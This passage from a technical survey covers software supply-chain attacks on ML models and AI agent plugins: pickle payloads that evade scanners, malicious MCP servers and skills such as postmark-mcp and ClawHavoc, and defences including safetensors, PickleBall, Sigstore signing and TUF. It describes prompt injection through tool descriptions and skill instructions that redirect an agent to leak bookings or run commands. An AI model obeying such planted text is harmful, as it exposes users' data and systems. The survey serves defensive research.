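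ShadowPickle, the attack that Pradhan and colleagues developed, comes in three versions. The first calls a little-known package from PyPI that can run commands. The second calls a Python file that the attacker ships beside the model. The third calls `collections.OrderedDict`, a standard Python component that scanners and loaders treat as safe, after the attacker has arranged for the victim to install an altered copy of it. The researchers made 1,000 malicious models of each kind and added 3,000 harmless ones for comparison. The table shows how many each tool flagged:

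| Tool | PyPI package | Accompanying file | Altered component | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |
| **Average evasion rate** | **42%** | **41%** | **63%** | |

Results varied widely around these averages. Two of the tools caught nothing, and Fickling caught everything only because it flagged nearly every model it scanned. ModelTracer did well but missed attacks that only read a file and printed it, since it doesn't treat reading as suspicious.

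The researchers also uploaded three examples to Hugging Face. The version with the altered component passed all five scanners there. Hugging Face's pickle scanner marked the other two as suspicious, but the remaining four scanners missed them.

The attack behind the 63% figure works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package, for example because the model's instructions include that step. By then the attacker's code is already on the machine, and Python may run it whenever another program uses the altered component, so the attacker hardly needs the model file. The result matters more as evidence of a weakness in allowlists. A pickle file identifies a function by name but doesn't include its code, and Python runs whatever code it finds under that name, so a list of approved names gives no protection once somebody has changed the code. Registry checks have the same weakness when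 a name passes to a new owner.

This case looks simple to fix. The researchers modified PyTorch's loader to check that standard components come from Python's own installation folder, and the modified loader caught all 1,000 models with no extra false alarms. The researchers wrote that they would disclose the attacks to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, the company behind Fickling. The paper reports no fix from any of them.

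Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a code number, which Python looks up in a table. In 2026, Qin and colleagues showed that a malicious file can also evade scanners by changing the table and then using the number, so the dangerous name never appears as an import. ModelScan reported nothing wrong with either of their examples. PickleScan flagged both, but only because the files accessed the table, and it did not identify the function they would call.

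### Judging what a call is for

Their own scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It lets the real loading library unpack the file, which removes the problem of hidden routes, and takes over when the library reaches the pickle instructions. It then works through them without performing any risky call, recording where each value came from and where it goes. For one malicious model, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept the two that mattered. A language model then checks whether the remaining calls make sense for rebuilding a model.

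DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. If one file in a thousand were malicious, that would mean about seven false alarms for each real one, compared with 254. The results are promising, but the developers built the test set themselves, and an attacker who knows about DITTO could write text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO also takes its list of safe functions from PyTorch's restricted loader, so a model that calls only the altered `OrderedDict` would probably pass.

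### Safetensors

The simplest defence is a file format that cannot hold executable code. Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by the raw numbers. The header gives each tensor's starting position and shape, so the library can copy the numbers into place without calling any function named in the file. GGUF, the format the travel agency uses, also restricts files to predefined kinds of data, but it includes the chat template, which is a separate problem.

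Safetensors has become a common default for new language models, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have found it secure. It protects only the files that use it, so the same repository can still contain a pickle file, or custom code that runs if the user allows it. The model's weights may also make it misbehave, which no file format can prevent.

Safetensors is also limited in practice because it stores a model's weights but not the program that uses them. The user therefore needs a library that already implements the model's design. Developers who want a single file that restores everything have to use a format that stores more than weights, and such formats have had more security problems.

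Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has a `.keras` format that describes a network's design in JSON. Loading one of these files can still run code, because Keras builds whatever objects the description specifies. By default, a setting called safe mode blocks layers with embedded Python code. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and other tools advertised as handling complete models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run arbitrary code, including the first officially catalogued flaws in Keras's safe mode. Safe mode also applies only to the `.keras` format, and Keras's older HDF5 files can contain code as well.

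Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that wording such as "safe mode" leads people to trust the settings it describes. That trust is risky when a setting blocks only the dangers its developers thought of.

### Restricted loaders and PickleBall

A restricted loader accepts pickle files but blocks calls to functions outside an allowlist. PyTorch has offered one, the "weights-only unpickler", since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. It stops ordinary attacks well, as the ShadowPickle results show, but it also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 contained a model it could not load. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off. Flair, a language-processing library, does this for all its users, who may not know it.

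PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. A model made with Flair should need only the functions that rebuild Flair's own objects, which can be identified from the library's source code. PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class, the template for its objects. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall allows that function. Otherwise it allows the class and does the same for each type of object the class can contain. This produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. Generating the lists took 9 to 30 seconds per library.

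When a file refers to something outside the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Many models contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them, and the placeholders allow these models to load.

The team compared four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

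| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 "malicious" models was harmless, so each of the two loaders refused one more harmless model than the table shows. The correction is small, but it shows that even specialists can mislabel these files.

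Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall refused, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library. The main cause was inconsistent naming inside the files, which looks fixable. For some libraries, the researchers also had to adjust the source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. A more basic limit is that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do something harmful. The researchers knew of no such attack but did not rule it out. PickleBall also identifies functions by name, so an altered standard component would probably get past it.

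Fixing the loading libraries has proved harder than reporting the flaws. Liu and colleagues told several maintainers about the hidden routes to pickle and got these answers:

| Library | Route to pickle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A NumPy archive inside a `.keras` file | Patched in version 3.9.0 |
| NeMo | A Joblib file inside a `.nemo` file | Patched |
| NeMo | A PyTorch file inside a `.nemo` file | Deferred, with a review after one year |
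| TorchServe | A PyTorch file inside a `.mar` file | Declined as an intentional feature |

NVIDIA acknowledged the deferred NeMo flaw but said it could not fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable". NeMo switches off PyTorch's restricted loader for the same reason. A developer who upgrades PyTorch for the safer default may therefore not get that protection, and has to check how each library handles the setting.

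### A clean scan and a known publisher

A clean scan means that one version of a scanner read the file and found nothing its rules forbid. This is useful because many real attacks use well-known functions that the lists include. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged 84 of 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face. A clean scan is much weaker evidence of safety if an attacker tested the file on the same scanner before uploading it, which anyone can do with open-source scanners.

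The result also applies only to the exact bytes checked, so it covers every identical copy, whoever uploaded it, but not the next version. An impostor who republishes a harmless model under a lookalike name will get the same clean result as the original author, and can replace the file later.

Knowing the publisher helps when a scanner cannot determine whether a file is safe. The most popular file labeled "caution" in Qin and colleagues' sample came from NVIDIA's account and had 1.5 million monthly downloads. This label means that the file calls functions the scanner cannot classify. A user who trusts NVIDIA could reasonably load the file after confirming that NVIDIA released it, but the account name alone does not prove that.

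## Malicious MCP servers and agent skills

A malicious plugin can run code on the user's machine, as a malicious model file can, or it can steer the model through text in a tool description or a skill's instructions. A scanner that looks only for harmful code will usually miss harmful text.

### Code and text in one package

The code payload is the more familiar of the two. Local MCP servers and the scripts in a skill run with the user's rights unless they are isolated, so a weather script can read the user's saved passwords. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that isolation depends on the application. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full rights in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes too.

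The text payload needs no harmful code. Suppose the description of the travel agency's weather tool also says that the assistant must include the customer's latest booking with every request. The model may comply. It receives the descriptions of all its tools together, so a sentence in the weather tool's description can also change how it uses the mail tool, even if nobody asks about the weather. The server's code only returns a forecast and some English text, so it contains nothing for a code scanner to flag.

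Malicious instructions are harder to spot in skills, because skills are meant to give the agent instructions. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a skill's name and description when a session starts, its full instructions when a request seems to match, and its scripts when the instructions call for them. One skill the researchers found, `autonomous-mobile-builder`, opened with a "mandatory response policy" that limited the assistant to one fixed reply, forbade it to explain itself and told it to act only by running commands.

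An attacker can also split the harmful part between text and code. For example, the instructions tell the agent to download a settings file, and a script in the package later loads it. Each step is normal on its own, and the attack works only when the agent does both in that order.

Earlier plugins gave attackers fewer opportunities. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023 and closed in April 2024 after few developers and users adopted them. Those plugins ran on their makers' own servers, could make only the requests listed in a manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. MCP allowed local programs and required no review. Skills replaced the fixed list of requests with free text, so people who cannot program can write them, and a skill does not have to declare what it needs to access.

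### Changes after approval

Users often approve a plugin once and then forget it. According to Li and colleagues, an approved skill can continue to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers used this persistent access to run live ransomware through a skill.

A plugin may also change after approval. The simplest way is through a new version, which will be fetched automatically if the configuration specifies "latest". An MCP server can also change its tool descriptions without a new version, because it generates the list of tools each time the host requests it. It could return harmless descriptions on the first day and different ones a week later. A user will notice only if the host compares the new list with the approved one, which is easier when tool definitions are signed.

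Some skills fetch instructions from the web, so their instructions can change after a review. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, describes one such skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It includes instructions for the agent to check for a new version every few hours and overwrite its copy of the skill with whatever the website supplies. The researchers put the number of users at 1.5 million and warned that Moltbook's operator could redirect all of those users' agents by changing the text on the website. They did not report that the operator had done so. They found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, fetched instructions from the web, as did 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

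A skill can also keep acting after the user has stopped using it. The setup script of `project-init`, another skill that Guo and colleagues examined, added a command to the agent's settings file, so every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Deleting the skill would probably not have stopped this, because the command was in the settings file.

### The postmark-mcp case

The first malicious MCP server reported outside a laboratory was a package called `postmark-mcp`. Companies use Postmark to send e-mail from their applications, and its staff maintained an MCP server of that name on GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies Jabal Torres of Postmark as the author of the genuine server. Another developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name.

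Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reported that the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code, line 231, which put an address at giftshop.club in the BCC field of every message, where other recipients could not see it. The package's developer could then read whatever the assistant sent, including password resets and invoices. Each message still reached its intended recipient, so nothing signalled a problem to the assistant.

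Koi's monitoring software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions, and the company's researchers then found the line. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept sending messages to giftshop.club.

The package's good record was much shorter than 15 versions might suggest. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for about two days. That fits a plan to steal e-mail from the start at least as well as it fits the possibility Koi raised, that an honest developer ran into money trouble or gave in to temptation.

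The amount of stolen mail is also uncertain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day but called its figures guesses. It assumed that a fifth of the package's roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 messages a day. Automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so 1,500 downloads could represent far fewer users.

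### ClawHavoc

A much larger campaign began on ClawHub a few months later. ClawHub hosts skills for OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a self-hosted AI assistant, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. People connect OpenClaw to their e-mail, calendars and messaging accounts and let it run commands on their computers. To publish a skill on ClawHub, a person needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. This rule delays an attacker with a new account by only a week.

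Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 after an OpenClaw assistant used by one of its researchers questioned the safety of the skills it was installing. The researcher did the audit with the assistant and validated every finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills in this campaign had professional-looking documentation and names such as `solana-wallet-tracker` and `youtube-summarize-pro`. Each had a "Prerequisites" section saying that the skill needed another program, such as `openclaw-agent`, which did not come with the skill. The instructions depended on the operating system:

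- On Windows, the user had to download a ZIP file and open it with a password. The password kept antivirus scanners from reading the contents, which included a program that recorded keystrokes.
- On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. The command was in an encoded form that hid its purpose. It fetched a second script, which downloaded and started the malware.

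The Mac malware appeared to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords from browsers and the Mac's own password store, keys for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, SSH keys and personal files. Koi inferred this list from the program and from what is known about this malware family. Its report did not establish how many people lost data or money.

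Two of the skills provided a working search of Polymarket, a betting site, but also contained a hidden command around line 180 that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever somebody ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the command. Another skill, `rankaj`, was presented as a weather tool but sent the assistant's settings file, which can contain passwords and access keys, to an outside address.

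Download counts did little to help users spot malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills reach significant download counts before ClawHub removed them, and they warned that anyone can inflate those counts. Koi also found 29 skills with names like `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`, meant to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. By mid-February, attackers were also presenting some malicious skills as security scanners.

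Removal was slow and incomplete. When Snyk published its report on 5 February, eight of the skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub. Jia, Zhao and colleagues later found copies of one, `clawhub1`, in an unrelated GitHub repository (*Skills Are Not Islands*, 2026). Developers often reuse skills by copying the files, which can lose the link to the original source and version. Searching for a malicious skill by name doesn't work well, since 58.73% of the 1.43 million skills in that study shared their name with another skill. Searching by digest would find exact copies under any name but miss altered ones.

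### Why the counts differ

Reports on malicious skills give totals from 76 to 1,184. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. On 16 February, it reported 824 after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, which is just under 8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the highest count, 1,184 malicious skills uploaded in the campaign, to the Chinese security company Antiy.

A wider study by Yi Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate. They collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of them (0.16%), according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

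| Count by | Date | Malicious | Sample | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 76 | 3,984 skills, including ones already removed from ClawHub | Confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills still unreviewed |
| Koi | Early February 2026 | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | Judged malicious, copies included |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Judged malicious, copies included |
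| Antiy | Later in 2026 | 1,184 | Uploads to ClawHub | Part of the campaign |
| Yi Liu and colleagues | 2026 | 157 | 98,380 skills from public registries | Malicious behaviour confirmed |

The count rose from 341 to 824 and then 1,184 mostly because attackers kept uploading malicious skills and researchers kept looking for them. Timing doesn't explain the gap between 76 and 341, since both counts date from early February and covered much the same marketplace. Snyk's 76 was a minimum because its researchers ran out of time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), and Koi's 341 falls between Snyk's two figures.

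The wider study found a lower rate partly because it included skills from outside ClawHub, the marketplace that ClawHavoc targeted. It also counted only skills that the researchers could confirm were malicious, which takes more evidence than finding a suspicious download link. Such links may no longer work by the time anyone tests them. Neither the 12% found in one marketplace during an attack nor the wider study's 0.16% is a general rate for agent skills.

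Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Ou and colleagues quote Cisco, a maker of network equipment and security software, as saying in March that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. The count is close to Koi's 824, but the percentage implies that ClawHub had about 4,000 skills, when Koi had already counted over 10,700. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks to be malicious. *ASTELD* credits the count of 824 to Bitdefender, although Koi published it as its own.

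All these totals count uploads, and a few people can upload many copies. *ASTELD* attributes 354 malicious skills to one account. Of the 157 in the wider study, 86 came from a single upload that imitated brands such as Spotify and DocuSign. Victim counts would be more useful, but the available figures are poor. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes another campaign, in July 2026, that reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole cloud passwords and SSH keys from developers. If attackers inflated the installation count, as they have done with downloads, fewer machines were affected.

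### What skill scanners catch

Security companies responded to these attacks with scanners for skills. To compare the scanners, Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench, a collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless. They recovered 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and related sources, using old versions of the repositories when the marketplace had deleted the files. Two researchers checked each of these by hand.

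These 703 skills were very similar. Fake prerequisites appeared in 607 (86.3%) of them, and two accounts had published 569 (81%) of them. Only 12 tried to take over the agent, for example by rewriting its goals. A scanner could therefore score well on the real attacks by recognising only fake prerequisites.

To test other tricks, the researchers had a language model add attacks to copies of ordinary skills. They gave each altered skill to a coding agent in an isolated environment and recorded what the agent did. For attacks made only of text, a second language model judged whether the agent's replies had changed. The researchers discarded skills whose attacks did not work, except for text attacks that the agent recognised and refused, so some samples are malicious in intent but failed. This produced another 3,214 samples, and the last 27 came from the scanners' own test files.

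The table shows how five of the scanners performed:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, full collection | Caught among the 703 real ones | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |

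VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, did well on the real skills because most of them led to known malware. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole passwords or keys. Sentry's scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 real skills, more than VirusTotal, based on Guo and colleagues' breakdown by type of attack. They nevertheless name Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders.

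Most of the scanners caught a smaller share of attacks in text than in code. The rules-only version of Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks in code and 18.7% of those in text. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, caught 99.2% and 74.8%. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the text attacks, so the detailed results do not support the statement in the paper's abstract that even the best scanner "collapses" on them.

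Sentry's scanner is prone to false alarms. It flagged 23% of the harmless skills, because they too install helper programs, run commands and ask for access keys. Whether this is tolerable depends on how common malicious skills are. On ClawHub in early February, where Koi judged 12% of skills to be malicious, the scanner would have raised fewer than two false alarms for each malicious skill it caught. At the rate in the wider study, it would raise about 150. The true false alarm rate may be somewhat lower, because the researchers used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as their harmless examples and relied on the marketplace's own screening, so some of the flagged skills may have been malicious.

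Combining older tools did not solve the problem. The researchers paired scanners for ordinary software packages with filters for malicious prompts. When they rejected a skill if either tool flagged it, they caught nearly all the malicious skills but also rejected most harmless ones. When they required both tools to flag a skill, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. The tools lacked information about whether an action suited the skill's purpose. A deployment skill may need to run commands on a server, but a skill that summarises videos probably doesn't.

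SKILLLITE, a scanner by Ou and colleagues, lists the sensitive things a skill does, then uses a small language model to infer what the skill should need for its stated purpose and to assess the difference. Small models can run on a company's own computers, so the company does not have to send private code to an outside service. On MalSkillBench, SKILLLITE scored 0.905 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Sentry's scanner scored 0.886 in the earlier test. SKILLLITE's score dropped to 0.807 on a separate collection based on the 157 confirmed skills, which suggests that real attacks outside ClawHavoc are harder to recognise. The scanner also examines only the files in the package, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the harmful part on a website.

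Researchers disagree about how often malicious skills use prompt injection, which is text that redirects a model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, and harmful code in all of them. Guo and colleagues call prompt injection nearly absent from their 703 real skills. The two groups seem to label attacks differently. A fake prerequisite is a written instruction that leads to a harmful program, so it can count as prompt injection or as an attack through code. Guo and colleagues present one as an example of prompt injection early in their paper, but they label most of the real skills as attacks through code.

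### Whether signing would have stopped them

If ClawHub had required signatures, the people behind ClawHavoc could have created keys and signed their skills. Each signature would have been valid and traceable to a week-old GitHub account. The Mac malware had an ad hoc signature, which records a program's digest without a certificate identifying its maker. The installation script also cleared the file's extended attributes, where macOS keeps the mark that makes it check a downloaded program before opening it.

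A signature on the skill would not have covered the malware, because the package contained instructions to visit another website that hosted it. The manifest would have listed a correct digest for the instruction file, but the attacker could still have replaced the malware at any time.

The developer of `postmark-mcp` could likewise have signed all his versions with the same key, so version 1.0.16 would have looked like a normal update to a user's software. Stronger identity checks would have changed little, because Koi found that he used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Pinning would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version, but a person who first installed the package after 17 September would have pinned the malicious one.

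A company could have blocked the attack with a verification policy that accepted a Postmark server only if it was signed with Postmark's own identity. Its software would then have rejected the copied package from the first version. This policy works only if Postmark signs its releases and the company knows which identity to expect. It suits well-known services, whose customers can look up the identity on the service's website.

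The same policy is harder to apply on ClawHub, where many useful skills come from hobbyists the user has never heard of. A user who accepted only familiar publishers would have avoided ClawHavoc but lost access to most of the marketplace. A user who accepted anyone with a valid signature would have let in all 335 skills.

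## How a signature binds a publisher to exact files

A policy of accepting only releases from a known publisher, such as Postmark, requires signatures that users' software can check. For models, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS covers a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer as one unit.

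### From files to a signature

A publisher could sign every file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together, such as last year's tokenizer and this year's weights. Each signature would be valid, yet the tokenizer would number words in a way the weights didn't expect. One signature over a single large archive prevents this, but then anyone who needs one file has to download and check the whole archive. OMS instead puts one signature on a list of files:

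1. The signing program computes a digest of each file. It can process several files at once and split very large ones into pieces.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a manifest with a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small file, by default `model.sig`.

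For files *f*₁ to *fₙ* at paths *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the publisher uses a private key to sign the manifest *M* = ((*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*pₙ*, *H*(*fₙ*))). *M* includes the paths as well as the digests *H*(*fᵢ*), so an intruder can't even swap the names of two genuine files without invalidating the signature.

The manifest is an in-toto statement, a common format for signed claims about software. A standard envelope format called DSSE joins the statement to its signature, and a Sigstore bundle adds the public key or certificate. The bundle is separate from the model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that putting the signature inside those files would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

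The coalition also advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and release. A second signature at release shows that the publisher meant to publish that model.

### Where the key comes from

To check a signature, the user's software needs a trust root, a key or certificate it accepts without further proof. OMS supports several kinds, which differ most in what happens after a key is stolen.

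The simplest method uses the publisher's own key. The publisher puts the public key on its website, and users save it. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything, and each user's software will accept it until that user removes the old key. The publisher has to reach every user and sign its genuine releases again with a new key. Keeping the key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, makes it harder to copy, but an intruder on the publisher's computer could still use the device to sign files.

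With a certificate chain, users trust a root certificate, and the root's key certifies the keys that sign releases. A company can keep the root key offline and use it rarely. If someone steals a signing key, the company revokes its certificate and issues one for a new key, and users keep the same root. The stolen key still works until its certificate expires, unless the user's software checks for revoked certificates.

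Sigstore, a set of free signing services and tools, removes the long-lived key. Google (2025) gives the reason: the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Signing with Sigstore works like this:

1. The signing program creates a temporary key pair, and the developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account.
2. The login service issues a token that confirms the developer's identity.
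3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to the temporary public key.
4. The program signs the manifest, and Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. A build system can sign without a person logging in. On GitHub, its identity consists of the repository, workflow file and branch, so a user can accept models from one release process and reject anything a developer at the same company signs by hand.

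| Trust root | What the user needs beforehand | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's own key | The public key | Sign until every user removes the key |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate | Sign until the certificate expires, or until the publisher revokes it and users' software checks |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and login service, and Sigstore's own keys | With the temporary key, almost nothing after a few minutes; with the publisher's login, get new certificates until the publisher recovers the account |

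As the last row shows, Sigstore doesn't protect against a thief who takes over the publisher's account, because the thief gets a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. The log makes unauthorized releases visible but doesn't prevent them, although Sigstore's post suggests that it stops a rogue insider from releasing models as the company. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the manual for its version of the signing tool, tells publishers to monitor the log for their own identity. If nobody at the company does so, a false entry can go unnoticed.

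The SolarWinds attackers had an implant in the company's build platform, so the normal release process signed their code. This makes the attack a poor example of leaked signing keys, though the Coalition for Secure AI cites it as one. A short-lived certificate would not have prevented it.

### Checking the download

The user's software starts from the bundle. For a model signed through Sigstore, it has four things to check:

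1. The public key in the certificate verifies the signature on the manifest.
2. The certificate comes from Fulcio, the signature is in the log, and the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
3. The identity and login service in the certificate are the ones the user expects.
4. The digests of the files on disk match the manifest, with no file missing and none added.

The software can confirm that the log contains the signature without downloading the whole log. The log arranges its entries in a tree, where each node is the digest of the two nodes below it. The software uses the signature and the neighbouring digests on the way up to recompute the digest at the top, then compares it with the one the log has signed. For a log of a billion entries, this takes only about 30 digests, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

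Red Hat demonstrated the file comparison on Granite 3.2, a language model from IBM. Red Hat's engineers signed and verified the model, then deleted `config.json` and ran the check again. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch", although the weights were unchanged.

An added file can be as dangerous as a changed one. An intruder could leave a safetensors model unchanged and put a pickle file beside it, hoping that a loading library picks the pickle file. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file before they run the check. But IBM's command skips two paths that belong to the download tool Git, so it doesn't check anything stored there.

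The identity in step 3 has to come from the user. According to Red Hat's manual, signing can run with default settings, but verification has "no sensible defaults" because the program cannot determine whom the user trusts. PyPI says a signing identity lets software report that "Alice signed for foo", not merely that a numbered key did. The user still has to decide whether Alice should be signing for foo.

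IBM's instructions show a complete policy, with both an address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and IBM's own login service. The user needs both because a different login service might carelessly or dishonestly confirm the same address for someone who has never worked at IBM.

### Three files and an intruder

Suppose a company releases a small translation model and signs it as models@example.com through Google's login. The manifest for version 2 has three lines, shown here with invented and shortened digests:

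| Path | Digest |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7b1f… |
| `config.json` | 3ac9… |
| `tokenizer.json` | e05d… |

The travel agency downloads the model from a mirror that an intruder controls. The intruder can send any files, with or without a signature, but cannot log in as models@example.com.

| What the intruder sends | Signature valid | Files match manifest | Expected signer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
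| `config.json` changed | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| `config.json` changed, manifest edited to match | No | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| `config.json` changed, new manifest signed by the intruder | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected only if the agency named the signer |
| Genuine files plus a pickle file | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Changed files, no signature | None | No manifest | None | Rejected only if the agency requires a signature |
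| All of version 1, with its own signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

An intruder who signs a new manifest produces a valid signature. Fulcio issues a certificate in the intruder's own name, the log records it, and every digest matches. The tool's Sigstore command takes an expected identity, which should expose the switch, but a developer in a hurry may copy that identity from the bundle that came with the model, and then the comparison always succeeds. The same happens if the developer uses a public key from the model's own folder. The agency has to get the identity from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as the company's website, and keep it for checking later downloads.

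Deleting the signature is a cruder attack, but it works on software that verifies signatures when they are present and accepts unsigned files. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. This is true if the user requires a signature from a named publisher, but the distributor can still choose which of the publisher's genuine releases to send.

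### Old releases

In the last row of the table, the agency asked for the current model and got version 1. Suppose the company had replaced version 1 because it had memorised customers' phone numbers from its training data. The signature on version 1 would still be valid, because later releases don't affect it. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't solve this either, because users can still verify a model long after its certificate has expired, using the log to confirm that the model was signed before then.

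The intruder could also send a different model from the same publisher, such as a cheaper one that translates badly. That model would also pass verification unless the signed statement includes the model's name and version and the agency's software checks them.

The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Samuel and colleagues presented in 2010, adds signed and dated statements about which files are current. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

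| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them have to sign |
| Targets | The files on offer, with their digests |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets list |
| Timestamp | The current version number of the snapshot, with an expiry date perhaps a day away |

A program checking for an update fetches the timestamp first. It accepts the timestamp only if the signature is valid, the expiry date has not passed, and the version number is no lower than the highest it has accepted before. It then follows the version numbers from the timestamp to the snapshot to the targets list, and compares the downloaded file's digest with the one in that list.

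In a rollback attack, an intruder sends an old timestamp to bring back version 1. The user's software rejects it because its version number is lower than one it has already seen. In a freeze attack, the intruder hides version 3 by repeatedly sending the newest timestamp the user has already seen, which works only until that timestamp expires. A first-time user has no earlier version number to compare and depends on the expiry date alone. The intruder can still block updates altogether, but then the user's software reports an error instead of installing the wrong model.

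In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, McCann (2026) argues that TUF resists stolen keys because it separates roles, replaces old keys and requires several keys to sign together. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because a server has to use it every day. A thief who has only that key can hide updates for a while but can't add a file to the targets list. If the root role needs signatures from three of its five keys, a thief with one of them can't sign for that role.

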